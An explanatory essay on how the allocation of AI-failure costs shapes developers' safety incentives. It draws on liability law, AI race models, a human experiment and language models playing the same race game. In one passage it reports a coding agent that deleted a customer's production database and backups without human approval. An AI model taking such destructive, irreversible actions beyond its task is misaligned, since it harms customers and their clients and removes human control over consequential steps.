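# Who bears the cost of an AI failure, and how that assumption steers safety policy

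## What does it mean to bear the cost of an AI failure?

When an AI system fails, somebody loses money, data, health or reputation. The loss may fall on the developer (the company that trained the general-purpose AI model behind the system), on a customer (a business or person that uses the model or builds a product on it), or on an outsider who neither built the system nor chose to use it. Who bears the loss matters for safety because precautions cost money and time, and a profit-seeking company will pay for a precaution only if it saves the company more than it costs. The company will leave other people's losses out of that calculation unless a law, a contract or a market price makes it count them. So anyone who predicts how careful AI developers will be, or proposes a way to make them more careful, has assumed something about who bears the losses.

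### Where the loss can fall

Private harm falls only on the developer whose conduct caused it. Suppose a company skips a round of testing and its new coding model wipes the company's own research files, while rivals and the public lose nothing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes private harm in its main model of an AI race. A developer that ignores safety risks a "personal setback" in which it loses everything it has gained so far, while its competitors carry on unharmed.

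Shared harm falls on all competing developers, whoever caused it. For example, if one company's model causes a disaster, governments could turn against the whole industry, and careful and careless companies alike could lose funding. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of markets for AI regulation, describes such a backlash and the "AI winter" that could follow. Some economists assume harsher consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing companies. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake.

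External harm falls on people outside the developer and does not appear in the developer's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm even if the developer records no loss.

Customers can bear the loss too. In April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent had been handling a routine task and no human approved the deletion. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS was the customer, but its clients also lost reservations and records, according to *AI Coding Agent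 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Those clients had presumably never chosen the coding agent, so the same accident caused losses for outsiders as well as the customer.

### Externalities, speed and equilibrium

An externality is a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for faulty brakes. A faulty brake endangers the people who bought the car or chose to ride in it, but also pedestrians, who did neither. Shared harm is partly an externality. If three developers have equal stakes, each bears a third of the danger it adds, and its rivals bear the rest.

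Internalising a risk means making the party that creates it bear its expected cost, which is the probability of the loss times its size. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s for doing this with a tax equal to the damage. Court-ordered compensation can have much the same effect.

Precautions also take time. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a careful developer incurs an extra cost at every step and moves more slowly than a careless one. If the careless developer is one and a half times as fast, its rival has completed only about 67 steps of a 100-step race when it finishes. How much the careful developer loses by being slower depends on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues assume that the first company to arrive has at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

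An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, and it need not be a good outcome. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which drivers can take care at a cost of 3 and cyclists at a cost of 2. If both do, total costs, including expected accident losses, are 11, the lowest possible. But if drivers owe nothing for the accidents they cause, they gain nothing by taking care, so they don't. Cyclists still spend 2 on care because it cuts their expected losses from 15 to 12, which brings the total to 14. Neither group can do better by changing its own choice alone, so the total stays at 14.

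### A test that costs 3 and saves 6

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that, without further testing, has a 2% chance of causing a $400 million accident, an expected loss of $8 million. A $3 million test would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $2 million. The test is worthwhile for society as a whole because the total expected cost, including the test, falls from $8 million to $5 million. Whether the developer runs it depends on how much of the $6 million reduction in expected loss goes to the developer.

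| Who bears the loss of 400 | Developer's expected loss, no test | Developer's expected loss, with test | Saving to developer | Runs the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | 8 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Three developers, a third each | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2 | No |
| The developer, which can pay at most 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Customers who see the risk | 8, through a lower price | 2, through a lower price | 6 | Yes |
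| Customers who cannot see it | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Outsiders with no legal claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Where three developers split the loss, the one that pays for the test gets back only 2 of the 6. The other 4 go to its rivals, who paid nothing. The developer with 100 to its name may owe the full 400 in law, but no court can collect the other 300, so it plans as though the accident cost 100. (Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.)

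A developer that bears a share *k* of the loss saves 6*k* by testing, so it tests when 6*k* is more than the test's cost of 3, or when *k* is above one half. In general, the break-even share is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents, so if the test cost only 1, even a developer bearing a third of the loss would run it. Because the developer here either runs the whole test or none of it, shifting more of the harm onto it has no effect until its share passes the break-even point. A law that raised the share from 10% to 40% would not change the developer's decision, but one that raised it from 40% to 60% would lead it to test. Where a developer can choose how much to test, care would probably rise more gradually.

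If the accident instead harms a customer with no right to compensation, the developer will still test the model, provided the customer can see the risk. Suppose a working model is worth 20 to this customer, who will pay up to 12 for the untested model and up to 18 for the tested one. Skipping the test would save the developer 3 but reduce the price it can charge by 6. Shavell reaches the same result for competing companies. Buyers compare the full price, which is the listed price plus the loss they expect to bear, so a company that saves on care loses customers to more careful competitors.

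The result no longer holds if customers cannot tell a tested model from an untested one. They then pay the same for both, so testing leaves a developer 3 poorer. Knowing the industry's average risk does not change this. If half of all models have passed the test, customers expect a loss of 5 and offer 15 for any model, so no single developer has a reason to test. Shavell thinks business customers probably judge risks better than consumers because they buy often and in quantity. Askell and colleagues are less hopeful about AI, because buyers who did not help build a complex model will struggle to find out how safe it is.

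### What a court adds

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. In the example, the developer would face expected costs of 8 without the test and 5 with it (3 for the test and 2 for the accidents that still happen), so it tests. Under negligence, a party pays only if the victim proves that it took too little care. Under a well-known American formula, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent. Here the burden is 3 and the loss prevented is 6. A developer that skips the test would therefore be negligent and face the full expected cost of 8, while one that runs it spends 3 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

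The developer runs the test under both rules. The remaining 2 of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. Suppose the release would earn the developer 4 before these costs. Under negligence, the developer releases the model because it bears only the test's cost of 3, even though the release costs society 5. Under strict liability, it would bear the full 5, so it holds the model back. This is Shavell's distinction between how carefully a party does something and how much of it the party does, and he finds that negligence controls only the first.

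To apply negligence, a court also has to know how much the test would have cost and how well it would have worked. Under strict liability, it needs to know only the size and cause of the harm. Under negligence, a developer may therefore run the tests that a judge is likely to have heard of and skip one that only its own engineers could have suggested. Even so, negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for Accidents*).

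### Harms that slip past courts and markets

All of this assumes that somebody notices the harm, connects it to the developer and finds it worth pursuing. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem as a market failure. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The cost of developing the product is then lower than its total cost to society.

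The testing example gives a feel for the sizes involved:

- *Diffuse.* Spread the 400 million dollars over four million people and each loses 100 dollars, far less than a lawsuit costs. Unless the victims can pool their claims, nobody sues and the developer saves nothing by testing.
- *Delayed.* A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a loss of 400 in twenty years as a loss of about 59 today. The test is then worth about 0.9 to it.
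- *Hard to trace.* If investigators can link only one accident in four to the developer, the saving falls from 6 to 1.5. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of being held liable, which here means an award of 1,600 for a loss of 400. That may well exceed what the developer can pay.

Any one of the three is enough to stop the test, even at a developer that the law makes fully liable.

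A victim of an AI failure may be unable to tie the harm to a particular design decision, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all contribute to the result, and outsiders rarely see how a developer managed its risks. AI companies are already subject to tort, contract and criminal law, but Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question whether those frameworks suit general-purpose AI. They are more confident that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

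### Three sizes of harm

The size of the loss matters as much as who bears it. Most AI accidents are ordinary, and somebody can afford to pay for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for a safer AI model. In the paper's economic model, the agencies bear the accident costs and the company that supplies the AI bears none directly. The paper covers only such lower-impact errors, so its findings about market incentives do not apply to catastrophes.

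Some losses exceed what the company that caused them can pay. In AI, an ordinary accident may easily become one of these, because many products often rely on one model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in it can spread to all of them at once. Once the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, further damage gives it no more reason to be careful. If the accident in the example cost 4,000 instead of 400, the test would prevent 60 in expected harm, but it would still save a developer with 100 only 1.5, so the developer would still skip it.

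Some losses would leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who thought that AI able to automate the whole economy might also lead to human extinction, in which case its developers would never answer for the casualties. The participant called the result "privatized profits but socialized harms". Such a developer still stands to lose its own business, which gives it some reason for caution, but only in proportion to its own stake. Gan therefore leaves losses beyond the laboratories' stakes out of the calculation. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they counted some of society's losses.

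### Who suffers first and who pays in the end

When a loss can be paid for, someone other than the person first harmed often ends up paying. Suppose a hospital group's AI tool injures patients, at the same total cost of 400. The patients bear the loss first, but a court orders the hospitals to compensate them in full, and the hospitals' contract lets them recover 300 from the developer. The developer now bears three quarters of the loss, so the test saves it 4.5 and it runs the test. If an insurer then takes over the developer's bill for a flat premium, the test saves the developer nothing, and it has no reason to run the test unless the premium is lower for tested models.

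*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current arrangements handle this chain badly. A contract can divide a loss between the company that supplies a model and the one that deploys it, but it does not bind the person harmed. The employee who approved an AI agent's last step may face blame while the designer of the faulty upstream component does not.

Companies in turn pass the loss on to customers through higher prices. In one of Shavell's examples, a product sells for 12 under negligence and 15 under strict liability, because competing companies add the damages they expect to owe to the price. Each company still has a strong reason to be careful, since preventing accidents lowers its own costs while the market price, set by competition, stays the same.

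## How does a race run when the careless developer alone suffers?

In the testing example, a developer that bore the whole loss paid for the test. In a race, it might skip the test because the delay could make it lose the prize. The race model of Han and colleagues shows when that happens.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps. At each step, following safety procedures costs *c*, and skipping them makes a developer *s* times as fast. Along the way, they sell products in a market worth *b* per round, which they share in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, far larger than *b*, and they split it if they tie.

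A developer that always skips the procedures loses all its gains to a setback with probability *p*. In each round, someone may also discover the careless work, and then nobody buys that developer's product that round. Han and colleagues treat this detection as a simple form of regulation.

The model has 100 developers that race in pairs. They occasionally compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earned more, rather than calculating the best plan. Some are always careful, some are always careless, and others are conditionally careful, meaning that they start carefully and then copy their rival's previous move.

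### Two thresholds in a short race

A race counts as short if the prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is much larger than the income per round from product sales, which can then be left out. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and careless developers who are one and a half times as fast. Two careful developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two careless ones finish after about 67 rounds and also get 5,000 each, or 75 per round, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. A careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, or 150 per round, again with probability 1 − *p*. The careful one gets none of it.

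Two careful developers therefore do better than two careless ones when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. For any speed, the condition is that 1 exceeds *s*(1 − *p*), which gives the first threshold:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That is the point above which the developers as a group earn more by being careful. It does not follow that care will spread. Suppose half the population is careful and half careless, so that a developer meets each kind equally often. A careful developer gets 50 from one meeting and nothing from the other. A careless one gets 150(1 − *p*) and 75(1 − *p*), a total of 225(1 − *p*). Care earns more only if 50 exceeds 225(1 − *p*), or in general if 1 exceeds 3*s*(1 − *p*). The second threshold is then:

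*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. In a large population, the 0.78 threshold also determines whether a single careful newcomer is more likely to take over a careless population than a careless newcomer is to take over a careful one. The same threshold applies to conditionally careful developers in a short race, because one careful round at the start is enough to lose them the prize.

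| Setback probability | Two careful developers, each | Two careless developers, each | Careless against careful | Careful against careless | Better for developers together | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Care | Carelessness |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | Care | Care |

Han and colleagues call risks below 0.33 the innovation zone, risks between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, and risks above 0.78 the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.6, which is in the dilemma zone, developers end up with 30 each when they could have had 50.

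When only the careless developer suffers from a failure, carelessness can still win even where universal care is an equilibrium. At a risk of 0.7, a developer facing a careful rival earns 50 by being careful and 45 by being careless, so nobody in a careful population gains by switching. But a careful developer still earns nothing against a careless one, which is enough to push a mixed population towards carelessness.

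In the dilemma zone, each developer already bears the full cost of its own accidents, so a court that made every developer pay in full for its own setbacks would change nothing in this model. At a risk of 0.6, a developer facing a careful rival raises its earnings from 50 to 60 by skipping the procedures, even after accounting for setbacks. Its rival's earnings drop from 50 to 0. The careless developer ignores the prize its rival loses, and no accident law would make it pay for that loss.

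More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers and the same speed advantage, the first threshold stays at 0.33 but the second rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, and one is enough to take the prize from the rest.

How safely developers act also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals, almost nothing changed. On networks where a few developers have very many rivals and most have few, unsafe play fell across almost the whole range of risks and speeds. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few of its members. These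 networks were artificial, though, and a handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another looks more like the original model than like a network with a few hubs.

### Why a safety rule can lower welfare

In the innovation zone, the payoffs are an argument against regulation. At a setback risk of 0.2, two careless developers earn 60 each per round and two careful ones earn 50, so a rule that forced both to be careful would lower each one's earnings by 10. In the compliance zone, a rule would be harmless but unnecessary, since care spreads anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should first find out which zone a race is in.

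*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, recommends regulating short races ("AI sprints") and warns against over-regulating "AI marathons". This advice simplifies the model, which supports a safety rule only in the dilemma zone, even in a sprint.

The warning about lost welfare depends on defining welfare as the developers' average earnings per round. This definition leaves out harm to outsiders and gives the same prize more weight when it is won sooner. Counting per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early moves straight on to another race of equal value. But if there is only one prize and the date of winning it does not matter, two careful developers get 5,000 each and two careless ones get 5,000(1 − *p*) each, which is less at any risk above zero. The innovation zone then disappears. Care would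 spread only above a risk of 0.67, so everything below that would be a dilemma zone. Whether a safety rule hurts the developers in a low-risk sprint therefore depends on how much an earlier finish is worth.

### Long races reverse the dilemma

If the race takes a million steps, the same prize is worth a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers earn mainly from product sales. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 and carelessness is never detected. Two careful developers each earn 1 per round, which is half the market minus the cost of safety. Two careless ones each earn 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 if *p* is below 0.5. Going faster doesn't increase their combined sales, because the market stays the same size, but they save the cost of safety.

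A conditionally careful developer earns 1 against another of its kind. Against a careless rival, it is careful for one round and careless for the rest, so it earns nearly 2. Only the always-careless developer risks the setback in that pairing, because Cimpeanu and colleagues link the risk to the safety steps that the winner skipped, and a developer that starts carefully against a careless rival does not win. The careless developer earns 2(1 − *p*) against either kind. Conditional care therefore spreads when its two payoffs add up to more than the careless developer's two payoffs. This happens when 1 + 2 > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.25.

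When the setback risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, careful development spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all careless. This is the reverse of the short-race dilemma, so Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking instead. Monitoring can then leave developers worse off. At a setback risk of 0.2 with no detection, carelessness spreads and developers earn 1.6 each. If careless work has a 50% chance of being detected in each round, careful development takes over and they earn 1 each.

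As in the short race, this conclusion is only about the developers' earnings. A customer or an outsider might well prefer the world in which everyone earns 1.

### When the careful rival shares the loss

Some researchers have defended the assumption that harm stays private. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with climate change, where everyone shares the risk, and with nuclear weapons, whose owners are less exposed to unintended catastrophes from their own arsenals. They write that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. But the users are customers, so even on this account some of the harm falls on people other than the developer that caused it.

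The supporting information to the original model relaxes the assumption that only the careless developer suffers from its setback. A careful rival also loses a fraction γ (gamma) of its own earnings when the setback occurs. At γ = 0 only the careless developer loses, and at γ = 1 both lose everything.

In a short race, it makes almost no difference whether the careless developer alone suffers. A careful developer that has lost the prize to a careless one has little left to lose, only its product sales. With 100 steps and no detection, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raises the threshold at which unconditional care spreads from 0.775 to 0.777.

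In a long race, the careful developer has a steady income, which the setback now threatens. The thresholds below use the same market of 4, safety cost of 1 and speed of 1.5, with no detection.

| Fraction γ lost by the careful rival | Conditional care spreads above | Unconditional care spreads above | Developers together earn more from care above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
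| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

When *p* is 0.4 and harm is private, a conditionally careful developer earns 1 against its own kind and 2 against a careless rival, for a total of 3. A careless developer earns 1.2 against each, for a total of 2.4, so care spreads. If the careful developer instead loses everything whenever its careless rival does, its payoff against that rival falls from 2 to 1.2 and its total falls to 2.2. The careless developer's total is still 2.4, so carelessness spreads. Care has the advantage under private harm partly because a careful developer keeps its income when a careless rival loses its own, and sharing the loss removes that protection.

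Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because the population has moved from universal care, where each developer gets 1, to universal carelessness, where each gets 1.2. At γ = 1, the threshold for conditional care coincides with the point at which care becomes better for the developers as a group, so the dilemma zone for long races and the case for intervening both disappear.

That gain depends on a weak assumption in the extension. The extra loss applies to a careful developer paired with a careless one, but not to two careless developers, who each keep their earnings with probability 1 − *p* however large γ is. This would be right if the two shared a single risk. But if each can cause its own disaster, and either disaster ruins both, they keep their earnings only when neither happens. At a risk of 0.4, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and two careless developers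 would earn 0.72 each, less than the 1 they would each earn with care. Care would then be better for the group above a risk of 0.29 instead of 0.5, and conditional care would spread from that same point.

Han and colleagues state in their published abstract that their results hold for collective as well as individual setbacks. Under their assumptions, this is correct for short races. For long races, the claim that sharing the harm raises welfare depends on leaving out the harm that careless developers do to each other.

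### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The payments per round came from the model, with a market of 4 and a safety cost of 1. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

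Only the winner then faced a possible setback, which would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the winner's risk was that maximum times the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe. So in the 60% group, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all its earnings.

These risks should have made a large difference. If both players always chose safe, each could expect 59 points. If both always chose unsafe, each could expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

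Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of decisions were unsafe at both 60% and 90%. At 10%, 64% were unsafe, a significant difference, but the researchers added that group only after seeing that the first participants had not behaved as the model predicted.

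One possible reason for the flat response is the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. If the maximum risk is 90% and your rival always plays unsafe, then playing safe once and unsafe from then on leaves you half a step behind, with no prize and about 17 points. Your rival wins, but its expected earnings after the risk of a setback are about 12. A careless loser faces no such risk in this game, though a real company can have an accident while it is in second place.

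Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. It has four strategies, the three from the original race and one that opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. The model reproduces the broad pattern, but it fits best when players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random. With stronger copying and less chance, it predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, which is very different from how people played.

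### Copying the rival and falling behind

When their main predictions were not supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's moves. The odds of an unsafe choice were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect is about half the size of the smallest of those estimates and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

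The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, the fear of falling behind. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being behind went with more unsafe play, but the result is only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, being behind went with slightly less unsafe play in the estimates. I would put much more weight on the response to the opponent than on the fear of falling behind.

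Both findings are associations, as the researchers say, and neither establishes a cause, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. The researchers also recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. But every participant had one rival and played for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted with less competition.

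### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure of 56%.

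Players with similar averages played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of moves, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. The models also responded differently to private risk. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12% to 15% of the time whatever the risk. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe play fell from 100% when the maximum risk was 10% to 54% when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is the strategy that earns a pair the most points.

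A sensible-looking move does not prove that a model worked out its interests or understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time, updated the state after a new move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven commercial models, so the results are a reason for caution about those models' choices, but not evidence that those models misunderstood the game.

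The models' instructions affected play far more than anything measured in people. Telling a model that the executive it was playing had a high rather than a low tolerance for risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. If companies delegate release decisions to AI agents, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than the size of the private loss, though this game is very different from such a decision.

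### What a £2 prize can show about companies

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people will be careful as long as they bear the loss themselves. Participants could see the risk on their screens and stood to lose all their winnings, yet they chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Company executives might do the same. But players could lose only what they had won in the game, a few pounds at most. A company with billions at stake would presumably consider the difference between a 60% and a 90% chance of ruin more carefully.

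A regulator also could not place a real race in one of the three zones without knowing both the chance of a setback and how much time developers save by skipping safety work. If skipping safety work made a developer 1.1 times as fast, the dilemma zone in a two-developer sprint would run from 0.09 to 0.70. If it made the developer three times as fast, the zone would run from 0.67 to 0.89. At a setback risk of 0.5, the regulator would have reason to impose a safety rule in the first case and reason not to in the second. Han and colleagues used a theoretical model because data on the AI race were hard to find.

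The finding that players respond to a rival's last move seems the most likely of these to carry over to companies, because it does not depend on the exact payments. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest more transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development, so that one company's carelessness does not set off another's. But carelessness could spread in their game because players saw every move their rival made, and companies see much less of each other's safety work. Showing them more would help if rivals turned out to be more careful than expected, but could backfire if they turned out to be less careful.

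## Will developers slow down if a disaster would ruin them all?

A careful developer could carry on after a careless rival's failure if the harm fell only on that rival, but a shared disaster would ruin both, so every developer has a stake in how carefully the others work. That might make them all more cautious, or it might make one developer's caution pointless, because a rival's carelessness could still ruin it. Economic models support both answers, depending on what they assume about the race.

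### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

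If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which borrows the idea, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may bring only a modest advantage, or because the disaster may threaten the wider economy.

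Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. The cut adds danger only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

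or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 0.4, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Shared ruin therefore restrains teams only to the extent that they prefer losing the race to a disaster. If enmity is 0, they all choose full safety. If it is 1, a loser gets nothing whether or not the winner's AI works, so sharing the ruin makes no difference to it. The short races under private harm were similar, because a developer that missed the prize had little else to lose.

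Between those extremes, teams are less careful when a disaster would ruin them all than when it would ruin only the winner. If only the winner were ruined in the same example, the loser would always keep its 0.5. Losing would then be more attractive, and the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.7 and a 30% chance of disaster. The risk is twice as high when a disaster ruins everyone, because a team can't escape the danger by letting a careless rival win.

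Information makes matters worse too. These are the chances of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its own safety until the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

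Adding teams usually raises the risk, as the table shows, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In all these cases, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival cutting corners, or slow down in the hope that the others will follow.

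### The calls to pace development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower development of the most capable models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

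In January, at the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as evidence that each developer would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was just another bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Sacks and others also warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had already partly conceded this, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist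 Party.

### Three ranges of risk

Fudenberg and Koh open *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with these calls and ask when profit-maximising developers would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two developers each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. The capability frontier is the capability of the leading developer. The safety threshold is the most capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing.

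There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both developers' profits can occur, with a hazard rate that depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold. A developer that pauses too late therefore remains in danger until safety catches up. A developer's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) when its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) when its rival's does.

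Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20%, safety advances at half of racing speed, and developers discount future profits at 30% a year. Both developers start on the threshold, and the hazard is constant everywhere above it. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year until disaster strikes.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of both pacing, in years of current profit | Value of both racing | What can be an equilibrium |
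|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 15% | 5 | 4 | Both |
| 25% | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

At a hazard below 10%, the developers would rather both race than both pace. A developer that races alone does at least as well as it would if both raced, because the danger is the same and a slower rival takes less of its profit, so nothing can hold it to an agreement to pace. At a hazard of 5%, racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, and the developers consider the money worth that risk because they count only their own profits.

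Between 10% and 20%, both developers do better by pacing than by racing, and pacing can be an equilibrium. A developer that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down to let it, and then both keep pace with safety. They can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing.

Universal racing is an equilibrium in this range too. If a developer is tied with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down doesn't slow the frontier or reduce the danger. Slowing down from a small lead reduces the danger only temporarily. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Both developers would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

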